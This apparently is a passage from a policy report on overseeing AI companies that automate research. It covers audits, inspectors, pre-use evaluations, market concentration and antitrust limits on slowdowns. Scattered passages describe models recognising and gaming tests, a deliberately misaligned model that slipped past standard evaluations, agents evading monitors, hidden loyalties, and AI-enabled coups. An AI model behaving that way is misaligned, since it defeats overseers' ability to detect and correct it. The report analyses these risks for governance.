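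Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the company's board. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote, according to Fortune's October 2026 article *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* The founders keep that control until fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended. Public shareholders therefore can't force the company to go faster, which may protect a decision like the January delay, but they can't force it to be more careful either. The trustees' influence comes mainly from choosing directors, not from any say over a particular model.

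Safeguards inside a company also depend on staff feeling free to speak. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak recalled being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

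The public record isn't enough to decide between the two accounts. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, especially if its secrets could help a thief build a dangerous model. But outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and if employees don't know which conversations are safe, some will probably say less. Automation would make each of these employees more important, because fewer people would know what the agents were doing.

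### Proposed remedies and their costs

Standard reporting would be the easiest improvement. California already collects quarterly summaries. Kwon and Casper suggest adding the test data and methods behind them, along with rules for what happens when a company reports a high level of risk. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state require companies to report their automation levels. Chan and colleagues want governments to collect confidential figures that include AI's part in high-stakes decisions and its attempts to subvert control.

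The companies would mainly object that secrets could leak to competitors or foreign intelligence services. Banking, nuclear and drug regulators handle comparable secrets, but only because governments paid for secure systems and expert staff. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give the federal testing centre at least $84 million a year. About 560 OpenAI researchers would use $84 million worth of computing for agents in a year, at the prices OpenAI charges outsiders.

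Reporting requirements also need penalties. Kwon and Casper list fines that rise with revenue, a ban on releasing new models until internal practices comply, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misdescribe internal systems. These penalties work only if someone detects the false report, so they still depend on whistleblowers or auditors.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of audit. The lowest takes a few weeks and examines one AI system, using ordinary access to several versions and a little private information. A more thorough audit lasts months and also covers the company's practices. Its auditors read unredacted internal documents, interview staff in several departments and do some continuous monitoring. At the highest level, auditors would continuously verify the company's systems, hardware and governance, and look for active attempts to deceive them. Auditing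 automated research would require at least the months-long audit, because it has to examine how the whole laboratory works. Audits need people with rare skills, and the agents may be doing different work by the time a long audit ends.

California has begun to prepare for outside auditors. SB 813, which the governor approved in September 2026, provides for independent verification organisations. An Assembly committee analysis describes them as, in effect, super-auditors that can judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient, as accountants sometimes have been.

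Outsiders now arrive too late, and requiring an evaluation before internal use would address that. Kwon and Casper argue that a model used inside the company should face the same safety requirements as a comparable one sold to customers. But it is hard to decide when internal use begins, because a model can gradually go from experiment to everyday tool with no launch date. Regulators could look at what the model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or lets it reach sensitive systems, but they would have to trust the company's description. They could instead require an evaluation before a model uses more than a set amount of computing power. That would be easier to check, but it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

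How much time a company loses depends on what it does while it waits. Under a two-week rule like Anthropic's, a laboratory that put four new models into use each year would spend eight weeks working with the previous model, which would slow its work but not stop it. A more serious worry is that the evaluation might miss the problem. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests failed to tell ordinary models from Hacker-Opus, a model that Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. If a model passes an evaluation before internal use, staff could trust it too much.

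Resident inspectors would avoid the need to pick a single moment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants with real-time access to monitoring data, and American bank supervisors station examiners at the largest banks. An inspector inside an AI company could learn which unreleased models exist, sit in on the decision to start a large training run and ask for an agent's logs on the day something went wrong. That would solve the problem Kwon and Casper describe, that officials have to know about a model before they can ask about it. Some companies and governments have shown interest in embedding outside evaluators, who could do part of this work.

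Inspectors would be expensive, and few people could do the job. Anyone able to judge frontier research could earn far more doing it, and an inspector who hoped to be hired by the company later might go easy on it. Giving inspectors full access would also increase the risk of leaks. Nuclear inspection is an imperfect model because reactors have agreed safe ranges for temperature and pressure, and no one has agreed on a safe range for 30,000 research agents. Inspectors could check whether the company keeps its own rules, such as its list of reserved decisions, but like the staff, they could not read the work itself. They would also need the legal power to stop a training run, or a way to reach someone who has it. The FRONTIER Act would give the secretary of commerce emergency powers, but for now, if an American company's research goes wrong before anything leaves the company, it is mostly up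 to the company to stop.

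## Arguments over whether fewer firms are easier to oversee

If it is mostly up to companies to stop research that has gone wrong, the number of companies matters. Some advocates of stronger oversight would welcome fewer companies, because a government can watch three laboratories more easily than thirty. Others think a single dominant laboratory would be the hardest to control. Nobody has tried either arrangement with frontier AI, so the evidence comes from other industries, economic models and how AI companies have behaved so far.

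### Fewer companies to inspect

Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that having few firms makes oversight more practical. Training a frontier model takes so many scarce chips and so much electricity that governments could concentrate on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 worldwide for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control. Reports from six companies would be enough to start a register of who holds the most advanced chips.

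Agreements are also easier with fewer companies. If every pair has to settle terms, three companies need three negotiations and ten need 45. Each extra company is another that might cheat.

But having fewer companies does not mean there is less research to inspect. Anthropic's agents alone produce at least 50 million transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. If two companies of that size merged, inspectors would deal with one company that had twice as many transcripts. They would save some effort on learning each company's systems but would still have to rely on automated monitors. Belfield's count of companies also depends on progress continuing to require ever more computing power. He accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken his case, and automated research is likely to produce better algorithms.

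### Room to slow down

A company with no close rival can more easily delay a model or spend more on safety. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Arrow's replacement effect, which economists usually count against monopoly, is an advantage here because it gives the company less reason to hurry.

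A firm with few rivals may have room to slow down and still not do so. AT&T's regulated profits paid for Bell Labs, but nothing in that arrangement made the company spend them on anything the public wanted. Firms have also slowed down with rivals close behind them. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in July 2026, and Anthropic later delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

Cutting the number of companies might not slow the race. Aghion and colleagues theorize that firms compete hardest when their technology is equally advanced, so two evenly matched companies could race harder than five unequal ones. A clear lead matters more than a small number of rivals, because a company a year ahead could pause for six months and still be first. No company has recently held a lead that long.

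Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the extreme case, in which Western countries merge all their work on AGI into one project. That would end racing between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. It would also end what Forethought calls races to the top, in which companies examine one another's systems or publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. The exchange of pretraining figures between OpenAI and Anthropic is a small example of this.

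A merger could either ease or intensify the race with China. A merged project would have more chips and perhaps a longer lead, which would give it time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response and try harder to steal the model. American politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it awkward to slow down.

### A single public project

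Belfield proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and the leading Western companies, which would carry out frontier training runs together. People often compare such plans to CERN, the European physics laboratory, but Belfield prefers the F-35 fighter programme as a model, because frontier AI has military uses and the United States would not want its adversaries to take part. He ranks his plan against the two alternatives on seven qualities.

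| Quality | Private companies | One national project | US-led allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If every quality counts equally, the allied project scores 10 and the other two score 16 each. But the ranks are Belfield's own judgements, and feasibility is a different kind of quality, since a project that never starts is neither safe nor legitimate. The F-35 is a discouraging precedent for feasibility. Belfield puts its initial cost at $400 billion and notes that it became notorious for overruns and delays.

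The allied project's advantage in preventing misuse depends on whether the allies can object. The Manhattan Project hid its funding from Congress and the vice president, and Belfield thinks a project involving several governments and companies could not keep a training run that secret. He also expects the American government to make the main decisions and notify or consult everyone else. Allies could withdraw in protest, but that would do little once the United States had the model.

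One of his arguments for a public project, that private money would run short, is no longer strong. In 2024 it seemed possible that the largest clusters would cost more than any company could pay, so governments would have to share the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic have since signed computing contracts with a face value of about $1.4 trillion.

Forethought very tentatively opposes a single project because it would concentrate too much power. It considers safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the project's model and compete to sell it. But a government could withdraw such a safeguard at will, whereas a company facing real rivals has to sell good products to survive. A single project isn't clearly more secure, either. It would present fewer targets to thieves and could draw on government protection, but what they could steal would be more valuable and might attract attacks sooner. Forethought's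 later note, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a plain-English draft treaty for a project with wider membership, though its author calls it unfinished.

### When there is only one developer

A regulator that oversees several companies can compare them. METR, for example, had reason to question its estimate for Anthropic because the figure for all developers was lower. With a single developer, nobody could make that comparison. Officials would depend on the company's experts to interpret its data, and automation would leave fewer experts to ask.

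Officials can also come to depend on the company they oversee. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control, is usually attributed to lobbying and the prospect of future jobs. But AT&T had an ally in the Defense Department because the military needed Bell Labs. In a public-private AI project, the government would be a partner and major customer as well as the inspector. Several companies can also capture a regulator if they lobby together, but they have reasons to complain about one another.

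Forethought argues that rivals have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. The evidence for this in AI is weak, because outside evaluators and employees have exposed most of the known problems, rather than competitors. A better argument is that a rival can replace a company that fails. Business customers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic within a year, so a regulator could halt one company without cutting off everyone who relies on AI. If there were only one supplier, halting it would cut off all of them, and officials would put it off.

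The most serious worry is that a few people could use AI to seize power. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on intelligence explosions, argue that checks between companies, states and branches of government work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. They add that automating important state functions could let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the same danger. Would-be dictators have needed soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse, whereas machines doing those jobs would refuse only if they had been built to.

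A single project would make an AI-enabled coup easier in two ways, according to Forethought. It could keep its best systems to itself, since no competitor would force it to sell them. It would also leave fewer independent experts able to find a secret loyalty, meaning hidden training that makes a model serve a particular person or group. No one has carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on reasoning about how one would work. Parts of that reasoning have some support from the tests that missed Hacker-Opus and from Anthropic's trial of agents with secret instructions.

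Having several companies provides a check on power only if they stay close in ability and independent of one another. Faster research could widen the gaps between them, and five companies that all took orders from the same government would not be much of a check.

### Spreading the models

Open-weight models spread capability before rivals catch up on their own. Anyone can examine them, and their owners can't cut off a critic's access. Chan and colleagues say the spread of capability could help preserve checks on power, and they want citizens' groups to have timely access to systems that can detect unlawful uses of AI.

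Open weights would offer less protection if progress sped up, because a lag of the same number of months would mean a wider gap in ability. They also do not show how a company does its research, so they do little for oversight of the laboratory.

Releasing model weights openly makes misuse harder to prevent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) warns that one motivated person with AI could do harm that used to take a team of experts. A company that sells access to its model can close an abuser's account, but nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Agreements to slow down also become harder to enforce, since anyone with the weights and enough chips can continue the work. Even *ai centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided forum essay against a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate.

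The harm from misuse depends on the field. Chan and colleagues think defence could keep pace with attack in computer security, because software can do both. In biology, a virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Releasing a strong programming model may therefore be a reasonable risk even if releasing an equally strong model for designing viruses would not be.

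### Competitors who agree to slow down

The fewer companies there are, the more easily they can agree on safety or anything else, which is why such agreements draw suspicion under competition law. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on a slower pace. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of everyone who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers argue that if the companies agree to move more slowly than they would if they were competing, customers get less for their money.

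According to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs accept that each company may decide by itself to slow down. They object to what the complaint calls a "shortcut", in which companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Competition law forbids agreements but not similar behaviour, so the plaintiffs will have to show that a day of public statements amounted to a deal.

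On the plaintiffs' view, Anthropic acted lawfully when it later decided to delay a training run on its own, but forecasters expected the delay to make very little difference. Firms acting together might achieve more, but they would invite a lawsuit.

Amodei had expected the problem. His essay asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because companies that compare safety tests are not restricting what they sell, and lawyers can probably defend that under existing law. A promise to delay training would be much harder to defend, and a waiver for conversations would not obviously cover it.

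The Trump administration was hostile to the request. Three days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at once. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that he gave this as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. By October the administration was using a blunter term, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Congress had been more receptive. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

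A slowdown's effect on competition depends on which firms it binds and what it requires. If only the leaders slow down, followers gain on them, as in Gan's model. If the agreement also binds newcomers, or sets safety standards that only a rich company can afford to meet, it protects the leaders from competition.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the National Society of Professional Engineers case, in which the Supreme Court refused in 1978 to accept safety as an excuse for suppressing competition. The engineers' society had banned competitive bidding, saying that low bids would lead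 to unsafe buildings. The Chamber is a business lobby and published the answers without names or a count, so they are a sample of expert opinion rather than a survey.

Companies currently lack federal guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the government's 2000 guidelines at the very end of its term. The Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the work as still under way in July. Meanwhile, companies can request a business review letter to find out whether the Justice Department would challenge a particular plan. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests, and his *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination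 Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

A law could avoid the problem, because companies obeying the same rule have not made an agreement with each other. But Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. A rule that applied automatically to any company above a fixed amount of computing power would give officials less room for favouritism than letting them decide case by case.

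### Remedies that leave the number of firms alone

Some measures would improve oversight or competition without anyone having to decide how many AI companies there should be.

Companies could publish their findings but keep their model weights private. This would weaken the claim that gains stay with the firm that made them, and if the findings included failures, outsiders could again see some of the work. DuPont's experience is fairly encouraging, since it kept control of nylon for years after Carothers published the science behind it. But in Burtsev's model, sharing methods for building stronger models can also accelerate the whole field. Publishing failed safety tests and the ways agents evaded their monitors carries less of that risk, although some of the details would help an attacker.

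Compulsory licensing is relevant to the same claim, and to the claim that rivals cannot catch up. The 1956 decree suggests that it would help firms that use AI in other fields more than it would help rivals at the frontier. Access to a licensed model would not show anyone how to train the next one. Unlike an open release, a licence can come with conditions. For example, a court could require a hospital software company to protect the model's weights and log their use, and could end the licence if the company did not comply.

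Shared computing power would more directly address the claim that newcomers cannot catch up. It could also give universities the means to test what companies say about their research. CERN is a precedent, as particle accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries, which pooled their money. Belfield lists existing and proposed public schemes in America, Britain, the EU and Japan, where the Fugaku supercomputer cost £585 million. Anthropic now spends about that much on computing every week. A public computer could therefore support independent checks and small experiments, but not a rival frontier model. An equal-access rule, like the one in the 1984 break-up of AT&T, could also require the big cloud companies to offer some of their new capacity to smaller developers on equal terms.

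Chip checks would restore some outside visibility into research without making a company share its methods. In one design that Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. The nearest precedent is nuclear inspection, which also tracks a scarce input and took governments decades to establish. Chip checks could reveal a large hidden training run at one company or at ten. They could not show what thousands of agents were doing on declared chips, so somebody would still have to look at the agents' logs.
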